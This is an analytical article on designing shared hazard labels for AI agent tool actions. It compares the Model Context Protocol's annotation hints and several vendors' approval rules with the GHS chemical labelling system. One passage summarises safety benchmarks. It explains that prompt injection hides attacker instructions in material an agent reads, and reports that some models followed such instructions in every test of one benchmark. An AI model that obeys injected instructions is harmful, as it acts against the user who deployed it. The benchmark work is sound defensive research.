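# Designing Shared Hazard Taxonomies for AI Agent Actions Across Vendors

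## Agent actions, chemical labels and the basic terms

A hazard taxonomy is an agreed list of the kinds of harm a thing can do, with rules for grading each kind and a standard way of stating the result. The best-known example is the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS), which gives manufacturers common criteria for deciding whether a chemical is flammable or toxic, and common symbols for its label. AI agents now delete files, send messages and move money through tools from many unrelated companies. The closest equivalent for these actions is a set of four yes-or-no hints in a software protocol.

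An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. When the model's output requests a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the model produces output with no tool request. A tool is a function the agent can use, such as "delete file", and a tool call is one use of it with particular arguments, such as the name of the file. An agent action is a change or disclosure that the agent causes outside its own text output, usually by calling a tool. For example, sending an email is an agent action, but drafting it is not.

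### How an agent acts through a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools that other people have made. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year.

The protocol has two sides. A server is a program that offers tools; a file-storage company, a bank or a firm's own IT department might write one. A client is the application that lets an agent use those tools. (In the Model Context Protocol documentation the application is strictly the "host", and a "client" is the connector that the host creates for each server, so a code editor with two servers attached contains two clients. Most discussion of tool labels, including the maintainers' own, drops the distinction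 and calls the whole application the client.)

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) illustrates the steps of a tool call with a weather service. The client first asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description, a schema that specifies which arguments the tool accepts, and optionally annotations, which are machine-readable statements about how the tool behaves. The client passes the list to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the arguments, in this case `get_weather` and "New York". The model cannot run anything by itself, so the application intercepts the request and sends it to the right server. The server runs the tool and returns a result (72°F, partly cloudy), which the client adds to the model's text.

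Any safety check by the client belongs after the model chooses a tool call and before the client sends the request. The application enforces consent rules in the Model Context Protocol architecture, and at that point it has the tool's name, its annotations and the exact arguments. It can run the call, refuse it or ask a person. The protocol's specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, and that clients ask for confirmation on "sensitive operations" and show the user the arguments before sending them. These are "should" clauses, which are weaker than the specification's "must" clauses, and the protocol doesn't prescribe how applications interact with the user.

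The specification also leaves "sensitive" undefined, so each client's developers have to decide what counts, and a tool's label is the obvious basis for deciding. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers described the typical case. A user asks an agent to clean up old files, the model chooses `delete_file`, and the client shows which files would be deleted before the call runs. The maintainers called such confirmation prompts the most common use of annotations.

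Harm can build up over several calls, so we also need the term "session", which means one run of an agent, with all the tools available in it and all the data it has read so far. MCP also had a narrower kind of session, a connection with its own identifier, until the maintainers removed it from the protocol in July 2026. An agent's run still accumulates tools and data without it.

### Four test actions

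Four ordinary actions are enough to try out most ideas about labelling, because each can do harm in a different way.

- **Reading a private file.** The agent opens a payroll spreadsheet. Nothing on the disk changes, but the contents are now in the model's working text, and usually on the computers of whichever company runs the model.
- **Deleting a file.** The agent removes a document from a folder. Whether anyone can get it back depends on the storage system.
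- **Emailing an outsider.** The agent sends a message to someone outside the user's organisation. No existing record is lost, but the sender cannot make the recipient unread it.
- **Refunding a payment.** The agent returns a customer's money through a payment service. The merchant can ask for it back, though the customer may not agree.

### The four MCP hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four annotations that a tool's maker can use to describe the tool's behaviour. The definitions below follow MCP's *mcp types*, the reference for the official Python development kit. The last column comes from the maintainers' March 2026 post.

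| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive updates; when false, it only adds things | True | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False | Retry safely after a failure |
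| Open-world | The tool may interact with an open set of outside entities, as web search does and a memory tool does not | True | Scrutinise the output for untrusted content |

The destructive and idempotent hints have meaning only for a tool that is not read-only.

Two of the defaults are "false" and two are "true", but all of them assume the worst. If the maker leaves out the annotations, the tool is treated as one that changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. A clock tool with no annotations therefore gets the same description as a tool that wipes a disk. The defaults are cautious, but they tell a client very little and work only where clients apply them. The Model Context Protocol maintainers reported that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. They also chose the word "hint" deliberately,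 because a server's maker can fill in anything. Whether a client should trust the annotations is a separate dispute.

Applying the hints to the test actions shows how much a vocabulary of this size can express. The entries follow one reasonable reading of the definitions.

| Action | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a private file | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
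| Deleting a file | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Emailing an outsider | No | No | No | Yes |
| Refunding a payment | No | Arguable | Depends on the payment service | Arguable |

The hints work well for deletion. They identify it as destructive, and a second attempt to delete the same file does no further damage. They work poorly for the payroll spreadsheet, which gets the same values as a public instruction manual would because no hint records whether data is confidential. Sending the email is "not destructive" on a literal reading, since it adds a message and removes none, so a client that warned only about destructive tools would not warn about it. The refund adds a line to a ledger and takes money out of an account, and the definition of "destructive" leaves unclear which of these effects counts.

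MCP added the four hints in its revision of 26 March 2025, and no revision up to December 2026 has changed them or their defaults. The latest revision, of 28 July 2026, was a large overhaul. Its change list has nine major items, including the removal of the opening handshake between client and server, but doesn't mention the hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The Python kit for that revision still includes them with the same defaults. The maintainers plan to release the next revision on 30 March 2027 (*A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

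This stability has persisted despite several proposals for change. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or closely related capabilities were open, and the Model Context Protocol interest group on tool annotations later gave the number as six in its charter. But new behaviour hints are not among the priorities in the Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap of 22 August, where the core maintainers warn that proposals outside the priority areas will wait longer and be held to a higher standard. The roadmap's item on "primitive annotations" concerns a different kind of annotation, which marks the intended audience and priority of a piece of content.

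### The GHS in outline

Chemical labelling was once in a similar state, though more of it was set by law. UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from the UN's training and research institute, lists the systems that the negotiators treated as major. The United States and Canada each had requirements for workplaces, consumer products and pesticides, the European Union had directives on dangerous substances and preparations, and the UN had recommendations for transport. The systems took similar approaches but differed enough that one product could need several labels, sometimes within a single country as it passed from lorry to factory to shop. *Background*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a chemical that could be labelled "toxic" in one country but not in another.

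The mandate to fix this came from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Its action plan, Agenda 21, called for a harmonised system of classification and labelling that "should be available, if feasible, by the year 2000". After a decade of negotiation among governments, industry and workers' representatives, a UN sub-committee of experts adopted the GHS in December 2002, and the UN Economic and Social Council endorsed it in July 2003.

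The GHS is a voluntary, published set of criteria and label elements from which national authorities select what they need. It is not a treaty, and UNITAR describes it as neither a regulation nor a standard. It binds manufacturers only once a country has written it into law. The European Union did so through its CLP Regulation (for classification, labelling and packaging), which Britain kept with minor changes after leaving the Union, according to HSE.

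Adoption by this route has been slow, and has evidently taken longer than writing the shared taxonomy. The 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development encouraged countries to have the system fully operating by 2008. The UN's Global Chemicals Outlook of 2019 reported that it was still not operational in more than 120 countries, mostly developing ones and economies in transition, though the number may be lower now. In 2023 the parties to a new Global Framework on Chemicals set 2030 as the target for all governments.

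One of the negotiators' guiding principles was to classify chemicals by their intrinsic properties. In this field, "hazard" means the harm a thing can do by its nature, regardless of how likely that harm is. "Risk" means the likelihood and size of the harm after accounting for exposure, setting and safeguards.

### Class, category, cut-off and label

The GHS works through four notions, which ordinary ethanol illustrates.

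A **hazard class** is a kind of harm, such as flammable liquids or acute toxicity in the GHS. For agent actions, the classes could include destruction of data and disclosure.

A **hazard category** is a grade of severity within one class. The GHS divides flammable liquids into four categories. Category 1 is the most dangerous, and ethanol is in category 2. A taxonomy for agents might put a permanent deletion in a more severe category than a deletion the user can undo from a recycle bin.

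A **cut-off** is the value or condition that separates one category from the next. For flammable liquids, a flash point of 23°C separates category 2 from category 3. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite. Ethanol's is about 13°C, so it falls in category 2, the more dangerous of the two. (Category 1 is for liquids that also boil at 35°C or below, and ethanol boils at 78°C.) The cut-off for deletions would more likely be a condition than a number, such as whether the user can restore the file for thirty days without help.

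A **label** is the hazard information given to the person or program that has to make a decision. A drum of ethanol carries a flame symbol, the word "Danger" and the statement "Highly flammable liquid and vapour". The label on a `delete_file` tool in MCP is the annotation `destructiveHint: true`.

The agent examples for category and cut-off are illustrations, since MCP does not define those grades. Its hints are closer to classes with only two grades each, and its only cut-off for destructiveness is the distinction between "destructive" and "additive" updates.

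### Where the comparison is weak

A chemical's properties are stable, and a laboratory can test them. Ethanol has the same flash point in Osaka as in Rotterdam, and a manufacturer who has measured it once can rely on the result for decades. The tools that AI agents use have no equivalent properties. This weakens the analogy with chemical labels from the start, but it affects how labels are tested and maintained more than the vocabulary of classes and categories, which does not depend on a thing staying the same.

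What a tool does depends on its arguments. The `execute_sql` tool for BigQuery, Google Cloud's data warehouse, runs whatever database command the agent supplies. The examples in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* include deleting rows from a table, dropping the whole table, creating a dataset and training a statistical model. A single label for this tool has to cover the worst of these, so a client that followed it would show a warning even before a command that only creates an empty dataset. Each call could in principle be labelled instead, because the client has the arguments before it sends them. But then a person or a program must classify every call as it happens, whereas a chemical company classifies a product once and prints the result on every drum.

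The correct label for a tool can also depend on its setting, even when its behaviour is fixed, so two firms could install the same tool and both be right to label it differently. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that "external", the idea behind the open-world hint, might mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond the corporate network, depending on where the server runs.

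The tools that an MCP server offers can also change over time. When the list changes, the server should notify clients that have subscribed to such notices. A client can also cache the list for as long as the server allows, which is five minutes in the specification's example. These mechanisms cover changes to the list and to the published descriptions. However, a company that runs a server on its own machines can rewrite the code behind a tool without changing its name, description or annotations. The client may then receive nothing showing that the label is out of date.

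## Why the same action gets different labels, and whether that matters

The case for a shared taxonomy rests on four claims:

1. Vendors now label the same agent action differently.
2. The differences cost money or cause harm.
3. Common criteria would reduce the differences.
4. The gain is larger than the cost of fixing terms while the technology is still changing.

All four have to be true. The evidence for chemicals was reasonably good by the time governments started adopting the GHS. The evidence for agent actions is uneven. Vendors' documentation shows that labels differ, but the harm has so far been inferred more than measured, and the argument for agreeing on terms now seems convincing for only a few terms.

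### Chemical labels before the GHS

The older chemical systems mostly covered the same properties, such as flammability and toxicity, but used different cut-offs. *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, compares the cut-offs for flammable liquids. The table below applies them to a liquid with a flash point of 135°F (57°C).

| System | Relevant cut-off | Result at 135°F |
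|---|---|---|
| US workplace | Combustible from 100°F to 200°F | Combustible |
| US consumer products | Combustible from 100°F to 150°F | Combustible |
| US transport | Flammable up to about 140°F | Flammable |
| Canadian workplace | Combustible from 100°F to 200°F | Combustible |
| European Union | Flammable up to 131°F | No flammability label |
| GHS | Flammable (category 3) up to 140°F | Flammable |

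The liquid and the measurement are the same in every row. An American manufacturer could have had to label the liquid "flammable" on the lorry and "combustible" in the factory, yet needed no flammability warning for a customer in Rotterdam.

Acute oral toxicity varied in the same way. The usual measure is the LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, and each system set its own cutoffs. OSHA expected that its own rule, Canada's, the European Union's and the transport sector's would all need new toxicity criteria under the GHS, so no major system had criteria that the others could adopt unchanged.

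Some multinational companies estimated that more than 100 different hazard communication regulations applied to their products worldwide. In the United States alone, four agencies regulated chemical labels under separate laws.

### How vendors label agent actions

Agent vendors also use the same label but apply it by different criteria. The clearest case is MCP's "destructive" hint, which OpenAI and Anthropic both ask toolmakers to fill in. The protocol's definition contrasts destructive changes with additions. Anthropic requires the hint on tools that "modify or delete data". OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* asks for it when a tool can cause outcomes that are irreversible or hard to reverse.

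Ordinary actions get different labels under these definitions. Emailing an outsider is not destructive under the protocol's wording, but it is under OpenAI's, because the sender can't take the message back. Anthropic's wording is unclear on this case. Moving a file to a recycle bin is destructive under Anthropic's definition, since the tool deletes data, but arguably not under OpenAI's, since the user can restore the file.

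The "open-world" hint has a similar problem. OpenAI lets toolmakers set it to false for a tool that works only inside a private account, even when another company hosts the service. The sales software company Outreach sets it to true for all its tools because they reach Outreach's servers, according to its *Tool Annotations* documentation. As recently as April 2026, OpenAI required the hint for tools that interact with "external systems, accounts, public platforms", which would have covered Outreach's tools.

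Labels matter mainly through what a product does with them, so the next table runs the four test actions through several vendors' confirmation rules. It draws on the following documentation:

- **ChatGPT.** OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The table uses "Allow read actions".
- **Codex.** This is OpenAI's coding agent, which works inside a sandbox (an isolated area of the computer). OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gives its defaults. The table assumes that Codex acts through its own commands unless it mentions a connected tool.
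- **Claude.** The row covers tools from Anthropic's public directory. Users and organisations can change the settings, and Anthropic lets administrators set tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked".
- **Copilot in VS Code.** As of March 2026, Microsoft's code editor showed a confirmation dialog for every tool that lacked the read-only hint.
- **Gemini computer use.** This feature lets Google's Gemini models operate a screen by clicking and typing. Google runs a safety system that can classify each proposed action as allowed, requiring confirmation or blocked.

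| Product | Reading a private file | Deleting a file | Emailing an outsider | Refunding a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Codex | No prompt in the working folder | No prompt in the working folder; prompt for a connected tool with the destructive hint | Prompt, because it needs the network | Prompt, because it needs the network |
| Claude | Can run without a prompt | Can require a prompt | Depends on the toolmaker's hint | Directory does not accept the tool |
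| Copilot in VS Code | No prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| Gemini computer use | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case | Case by case |

Vendors agree more than their definitions suggest, and they seem to share the distinction between reading things and changing them. Products with fixed rules generally let an agent read the payroll spreadsheet without asking the user, but generally stop before sending an email. In 2025 documentation, Google described its Gmail assistant as also asking the user to confirm before sending.

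The disagreements are about which changes should require the user's approval. Codex can delete a file in its working folder without asking for approval, but it always needs approval to make the same deletion through a connected tool that carries the destructive hint. ChatGPT can carry out a financial transaction if the user approves it, while Anthropic doesn't allow tools that move money in its directory.

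OpenAI's products also label risk differently from one another. ChatGPT's permission settings distinguish "low-risk" from higher-risk actions. Codex's optional automatic reviewer rates risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI's page for workplace administrators has a setting called "Important actions". These scales may be consistent with one another, but a toolmaker could not easily tell from the names which actions belong at which level.

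A vendor could reply, with some justification, that its rules should be different because its users are. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say that, among the protocol's users, developers of autonomous agents find confirmation prompts a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations than currently exist. A single rule about when to interrupt the user would serve one of these groups badly.

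But this is a reason for vendors to respond differently to a label, which they can do while agreeing on what it means. The owner of a sandbox can allow every deletion without labeling deletion harmless. Codex's leniency in the working folder and Anthropic's ban on money-moving tools are both choices about how to respond, and a shared taxonomy could leave both unchanged. The conflicting definitions of "destructive" are harder to defend on these grounds, since an email is just as hard to recall whether it is sent from Claude or ChatGPT.

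### What the differences cost

OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (2012), the rule that aligned US workplace chemical labels with the GHS, estimated annual benefits of $757 million and annual costs of $201 million, in 2010 dollars.

| Annual benefits | $ million | Annual costs | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved by safety managers and logistics staff | 475.2 | Training employees | 95.4 |
| Fewer deaths, injuries and illnesses | 250.0 | Familiarising managers, and related costs | 59.0 |
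| Cheaper updating of data sheets and labels | 32.2 | Printing labels in colour | 24.1 |
| | | Reclassifying chemicals and rewriting data sheets and labels | 22.5 |

The closest figure to the cost of duplicate labels is the $32.2 million for updating data sheets and labels, only about 4% of the benefits. OSHA expected most of the gain to go to the people who had to find and use the information. It also expected the rule to prevent 43 deaths and 521 injuries and illnesses a year.

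These figures are forecasts, and we should not rely on them too heavily. OSHA's estimates ranged from 22 to 215 deaths prevented and from $431 million to about $1.6 billion in net benefits, though even the low estimate of net benefits is well above zero. OSHA left the savings from easier international trade out of the total because it could not quantify them. When it proposed the rule in *Hazard Communication* (2009), it asked for comments on how far the benefits depended on other countries harmonising as well.

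No comparable estimate seems to exist for agent tools. The available figures cover the burden of having to label tools at all. In an April 2026 version of its help pages, Anthropic attributed 30% of rejections from its directory to missing annotations. Those toolmakers had to change their code and resubmit, but they would have had to do so even if every vendor used the same labels.

Satisfying two vendors probably adds little work for the toolmaker. Someone who lists the same email tool with OpenAI and Anthropic has one destructive hint to fill in and two definitions to consult. The cautious choice is to set the hint to true everywhere. Otherwise, the toolmaker can serve different annotations to different clients and maintain both versions. Either option takes much less work than relabelling chemical drums.

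The more worrying effect is on users. Suppose a toolmaker follows the protocol's wording and marks an email tool as not destructive. Codex always requires approval for a connected tool that advertises the destructive hint. For other tools with side effects, OpenAI's documentation says only that Codex "can" ask for approval. The email tool's label is correct under the protocol's definition, but users lose the guaranteed approval step that Codex's developers built around a different definition.

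Labels can also be too cautious. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest, as an example of a useful policy, blocking open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. Under this policy, an agent that opened the payroll spreadsheet would lose access to every Outreach tool but keep access to a rival sales service whose developers had followed OpenAI's definition, even if the two services handled data identically.

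Both cases follow from published rules, but neither is a recorded incident, and the present harm may well be modest. The maintainers reported in March 2026 that most clients treat the user's decision to install a server as the sign of trust and make no finer distinction. A wrong label does little damage in a client that barely uses labels. The harm will grow if clients start to rely on labels, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's directory requirements suggest they intend to do.

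### Whether common criteria would help

The history of the four MCP hints is some evidence that a common vocabulary is not enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Outreach all started from the same published hints but interpreted them differently. The protocol gives "destructive" a short definition with no worked cases for email, refunds or recycle bins, so each vendor decided those cases itself. Chemical regulators had a similar experience with "flammable", and the GHS added an agreed flash point for each category.

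Research on agent safety has run into the same difficulty. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks (fixed sets of test situations with scoring rules) published between April 2023 and March 2026. It sorts them into ten risk categories and finds uneven coverage. Nine benchmarks had multi-agent risks as a main subject, five had tool misuse, and none had robustness, meaning whether an agent behaves consistently when the wording or circumstances change slightly.

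They then ran twelve models through four of the benchmarks:

- **AgentHarm** tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that a user requests.
- **AgentDojo** and **InjecAgent** both test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.
- **ODCV-Bench** tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints under pressure to meet a target.

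If "safe" meant the same thing in each benchmark, the four rankings of the models should have been similar. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common, was only 0.10. The p-value was 0.94, meaning that random rankings would show at least this much agreement about 94% of the time. Grok 4.20 had the worst score on AgentHarm, where it failed 74% of the tests, and the best on AgentDojo, where it failed 40%.

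This is weaker evidence for a shared taxonomy than it appears. It involves three different kinds of risk, and there is no reason why a model that refuses harmful requests should also resist hidden instructions, just as chemists do not expect flammable liquids to be the most toxic. The overall figure is also statistically weak because Li and colleagues calculated it from the eleven models with complete results, and ten of those scored zero on InjecAgent, so one of the four rankings is almost entirely a tie.

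Comparing the two prompt-injection benchmarks is more informative, because they nominally measure the same risk. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each followed the attacker's instructions in every AgentDojo test and in none of the InjecAgent tests. A buyer who asked whether these models were vulnerable to prompt injection could have got either answer from a reputable benchmark. Both benchmarks used the same category name, but their attacks, simulated environments and number of tests differed.

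The study rates models, while a hazard label describes a tool or an action, so its findings apply to agent labels only by analogy. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement would remain after agreeing on a list of risks, unless the list came with criteria and tests. The researchers recommend a common set of eight to ten benchmarks instead of continuing to add new ones.

Common criteria would probably remove the differences in labels caused by loose wording, such as whether an email counts as destructive. They would remove fewer of the differences caused by the setting, such as what counts as "external" on a corporate network. People who classify chemicals still disagreed about some substances after they had common criteria, so it is unreasonable to expect complete agreement about tools.

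### The cost of fixing terms early

Vendors might find better labels by competing than by negotiating. For example, Google's run-time classification avoids the problem that one tool can do both harmless and dangerous things. Codex's automatic reviewer assesses whether the user has authorised a high-risk action, which no fixed label on a tool could record. A committee that had settled on a complete taxonomy in early 2025 might not have anticipated either approach.

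However, competition works less well for the labels themselves. Users see one product's prompts at a time, so they have little basis for judging whether another vendor's definition of "destructive" would have caught more mistakes. Toolmakers see several definitions, but they have to satisfy whichever vendors control the directories. Competition may well produce better methods of classifying actions, but it is less clear why it would lead vendors to agree on what an existing word means.

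An early standard could also make a mistake permanent. The destructive hint may be an example, since its original definition still stands and leaves out the email that can't be recalled. If a vocabulary of four terms is this hard to revise, one with forty would be harder.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a partial remedy in a field called `_meta`, where a vendor can attach its own labels to a tool under its own name. OpenAI, for instance, uses it to mark the tool that identifies which account a user has connected. MCP's maintainers recommend trying new annotations there and proposing them for the standard once there is evidence from real use. But other vendors' clients will ignore a label they don't recognise, so a trial can show that a label is useful within one company's products but not that outsiders will apply it consistently.

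Waiting to adopt shared labels can also be expensive. OSHA acknowledged the benefits of international harmonisation when it issued its first labelling rule in 1983, but it didn't adopt the GHS until 2012. By then a large workforce had learned the old system, and training employees and managers accounted for about three-quarters of the estimated cost of switching. For agents, much of the relearning would be code changes, which cost less than training people, so the chemical example probably overstates how expensive delay would be.

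It may also overstate the gain from acting. OSHA considered leaving the GHS voluntary for US employers and, separately, adopting only parts of it. The agency rejected both options because it thought they would lose a significant share of the benefits, although it could not quantify the loss. Any shared taxonomy for agents would, for now, be voluntary and probably partial.

The case for fixing a large taxonomy now looks weak, and much weaker than the case for agreeing on the terms that toolmakers already have to fill in. The destructive hint is part of the standard, and vendors already build approval rules on it. Agreeing on a cut-off for it, and on whether the email and recycle bin examples count as destructive, would take little effort and would leave everyone free to experiment with further labels.

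## Hazard and risk: what exactly is being classified

Before vendors can agree on a cut-off for "destructive", they have to agree on whether the label describes a tool's hazard or the risk the tool poses in a particular firm's installation.

The tenth edition of the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) gives the formula hazard × exposure = risk. The formula shows that reducing either hazard or exposure reduces the risk, though it can't be used for arithmetic because a classification such as "category 2 flammable liquid" is not a number. Ethanol in a sealed drum is as flammable as ethanol in an open bucket beside a stove, but much less likely to burn anyone. Similarly, a `delete_file` tool has the same hazard on a test machine full of dummy files as on a finance department's server, but the risk is far higher on the server.

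### Why the GHS leaves out exposure

The GHS harmonises hazard criteria, labels and safety data sheets, the longer documents that accompany chemicals at work. It leaves risk assessment and control measures, such as limits on how much vapour workers may breathe, to national authorities.

The older systems all combined hazard and risk, but in different ways. Transport rules covered fire, explosion and acute poisoning but not chronic effects, because of the exposures regulators expected in transport. Drug regulators had already judged the risk of a prescribed dose acceptable, so patient information described that risk and not every hazard of the ingredients.

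Leaving exposure out of the classification probably made agreement much easier, because a transport regulator and a factory inspector could accept the same flash point without agreeing on how long people spend near the liquid or how much danger they should tolerate.

Even in the GHS, classification refers only "principally" to a substance's intrinsic properties. A footnote also allows for its pressure and temperature, and for flammable gases it gives off on contact with water, so a substance can have a hazard label for a reaction that happens only under certain conditions.

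### Annex 5: when a label may reflect risk

Annex 5 of the GHS describes an exception for consumer products. A national authority may leave a chronic hazard, such as cancer, off the label if consumers are unlikely to take in enough of the substance to harm them. The annex's example is the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which requires a chronic hazard label only if a product meets two conditions:

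1. The product meets the criteria for a chronic hazard.
2. A risk assessment shows that it could cause substantial illness or injury in reasonably foreseeable use, or if a child swallows it.

For chronic hazards other than cancer, the assessor calculates an acceptable daily intake and compares it with a deliberately high estimate of exposure. The estimate might assume that someone uses the whole product in a day and absorbs all the hazardous ingredient. If the estimate exceeds the acceptable intake, the assessor can make a more detailed one, but without it the product gets the label. For cancer, the agency recommends a label when the extra lifetime risk is above one in a million.

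The United Nations text gives arguments for and against basing labels on hazard. Such labels respect users' right to know and encourage them to choose less hazardous products, and exposure in the home is hard to predict. However, some research indicates that too many warnings distract consumers from the hazards most likely to injure them.

Under the annex, only public authorities can use the exception, and only for chronic hazards in consumer products. Classification by hazard still comes first, and the exposure estimates have to be cautious.

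The exception can still fail, because a builder who uses a household paint every day may have far more exposure than the assessor assumed. The GHS also doesn't harmonise the risk assessment, so two countries could both follow it and require different warnings on the same paint.

### Titanium dioxide and the meaning of "intrinsic"

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, toys and medicines. In 2016 France proposed that the European Union classify it as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation. In 2017 the EU chemicals agency's Committee for Risk Assessment supported a lower category, "suspected" carcinogen. The European Commission adopted this lower category in a 2019 regulation.

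The classification covered only titanium dioxide powder containing 1% or more of particles no wider than 10 micrometres, according to the General Court of the European Union's *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022). According to an attached note, the hazard arises when someone inhales so much dust that the lungs can no longer clear it properly.

Manufacturers and users of the pigment challenged the classification. The General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled it in November 2022 on two grounds, summarised in *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022).

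One ground concerned the committee's evidence, a study of inhaled particles. The committee had to check that the lungs were not overloaded with dust, because an overload could make the results unreliable. Titanium dioxide particles form clumps that are less dense than the separate particles, so the same mass takes up more room in the lung. The committee used the higher density of separate particles, so it risked underestimating how full the lungs were. The General Court held that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors and that its conclusion about the lung load was implausible.

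The other ground concerned the kind of hazard. EU law allows a carcinogen classification only for a substance with the intrinsic property of causing cancer. The General Court read "intrinsic" literally, to mean properties a substance has "in and of itself". The hazard here arose only in overloaded lungs, from particles of a certain form and size in sufficient quantity. The committee itself had described the hazard as "non-intrinsic in a classical sense".

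France and the European Commission appealed. In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to overturn the judgment. In her view, intrinsic properties include hazards from "a specific form, physical state, characteristic or use" (quoted in Kila, 2025, *Titanium Dioxide*, an article for a law firm that welcomed the eventual result as a win for industry).

The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025, but for narrower reasons. *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) explains that the General Court had exceeded its role by deciding for itself whether the density value was appropriate, which was a scientific question. The annulment still stood because the committee had not taken all the relevant factors into account. Kila reports that the judges found nothing in the committee's opinion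 to show that it had properly considered clumping when it chose the density.

The Court of Justice did not rule on whether the literal definition of "intrinsic" is correct, because it treated the General Court's discussion of the term as an addition that could not change the outcome. RIVM (2025), the Dutch public health institute, notes that the EU regulation does not define "intrinsic property" either, and argues that a ruling would have helped.

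Neither court found titanium dioxide safe. Inhaled particles can cause tumours in rats, but scientists still disagree about whether the same could happen in people. RIVM supports the "suspected" label as a precaution, though EU law no longer requires that label.

The General Court's definition seems too strict if it excludes any hazard that depends on quantity. Acute toxicity also depends on quantity, and regulators grade it by the lethal dose. A better argument for the General Court's result is that the tumours may come from fine dust in general, which would make the hazard a property of the dust rather than of titanium dioxide. The Advocate General's definition seems too broad, because if a hazard can come from a substance's "use", it is hard to distinguish hazard from risk.

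### The tool, the call or the deployment

An agent taxonomy would face the same dispute unless it defined in advance what it was classifying. There are three main candidates.

| Unit | Who can classify it, and when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | The toolmaker, before release | The label has to cover the worst possible call |
| The call with its arguments | The client, just before sending it | Someone or something has to judge every call |
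| The deployment, including permissions and network | The operator, at installation | The label may be wrong at another firm |

Suppose a firm installs a tool called `run_query`, which sends any command in SQL, the standard database language, to its customer database. The agent might send any of these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = 7` | Reads one name |
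| `SELECT purge_old_orders()` | Runs a function stored in the database, which may delete orders |
| `DROP TABLE customers` | Deletes the whole customer table |

Like BigQuery's `execute_sql`, `run_query` needs a tool label that covers erasure, even though the first command only reads. The middle command looks like a read but may not be one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) warns that an opening SELECT is not enough to show that a command only reads. Deployment also matters, because the attempt to delete the table will fail if the firm gives the tool a read-only database account.

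Toolmakers can avoid some of this difficulty by splitting their tools. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and gave each a draft label, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible. One database server in the registry has a `read_query` tool labeled R0 and a `write_query` tool labeled R4, so a client can tell reads from writes without interpreting any SQL. But R0 means only that a tool changes nothing, and the rows it reads could still be confidential.

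The meaning of "external" in the open-world hint also depends on the deployment, even when the tool and its arguments are identical. For example, a developer who runs a server for searching a company's wiki on a laptop could reasonably call the wiki external, while the IT department, running the same server inside the corporate network, could call it internal.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers advise treating anything a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content. This is prudent, but it doesn't settle whether a company wiki is external, because the toolmaker has to fill in the hint about whether a tool reaches external content, and only the operator knows where the company's network ends.

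The classification would be clearer if the toolmaker stated that the tool contacts an address chosen by the operator, and the operator stated whether that address is inside the firm. For an email tool, the classification would also depend on the recipient's address, which appears only in the arguments of each call.

### Whether agent actions have intrinsic hazards

A sceptic could conclude that agent actions have no intrinsic hazard, because the harm they do depends on context. It depends partly on what a call's arguments refer to. Deleting a scratch copy is harmless, but deleting the only copy of a contract could be very harmful. The same action can also be reversible in one setting and permanent in another, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they closed browser tabs containing unsaved text. And the Model Context Protocol maintainers say that whether a `search_emails` tool is dangerous depends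 on the agent's other tools. If the sceptic is right, any fixed label will be either wrong in many settings or too cautious to be useful.

The harm a tool call can do depends on the conditions in which it runs. This is a good argument against putting risk on a tool's label, but a weaker one against labelling hazard. The same is true of chemicals. Ethanol doesn't burn without air and a source of ignition, but regulators still classify it as flammable because it can burn when both are present. Similarly, `delete_file` can remove a file, and a tool that only looks up the weather cannot, whatever arguments it receives. The value of the file affects the risk.

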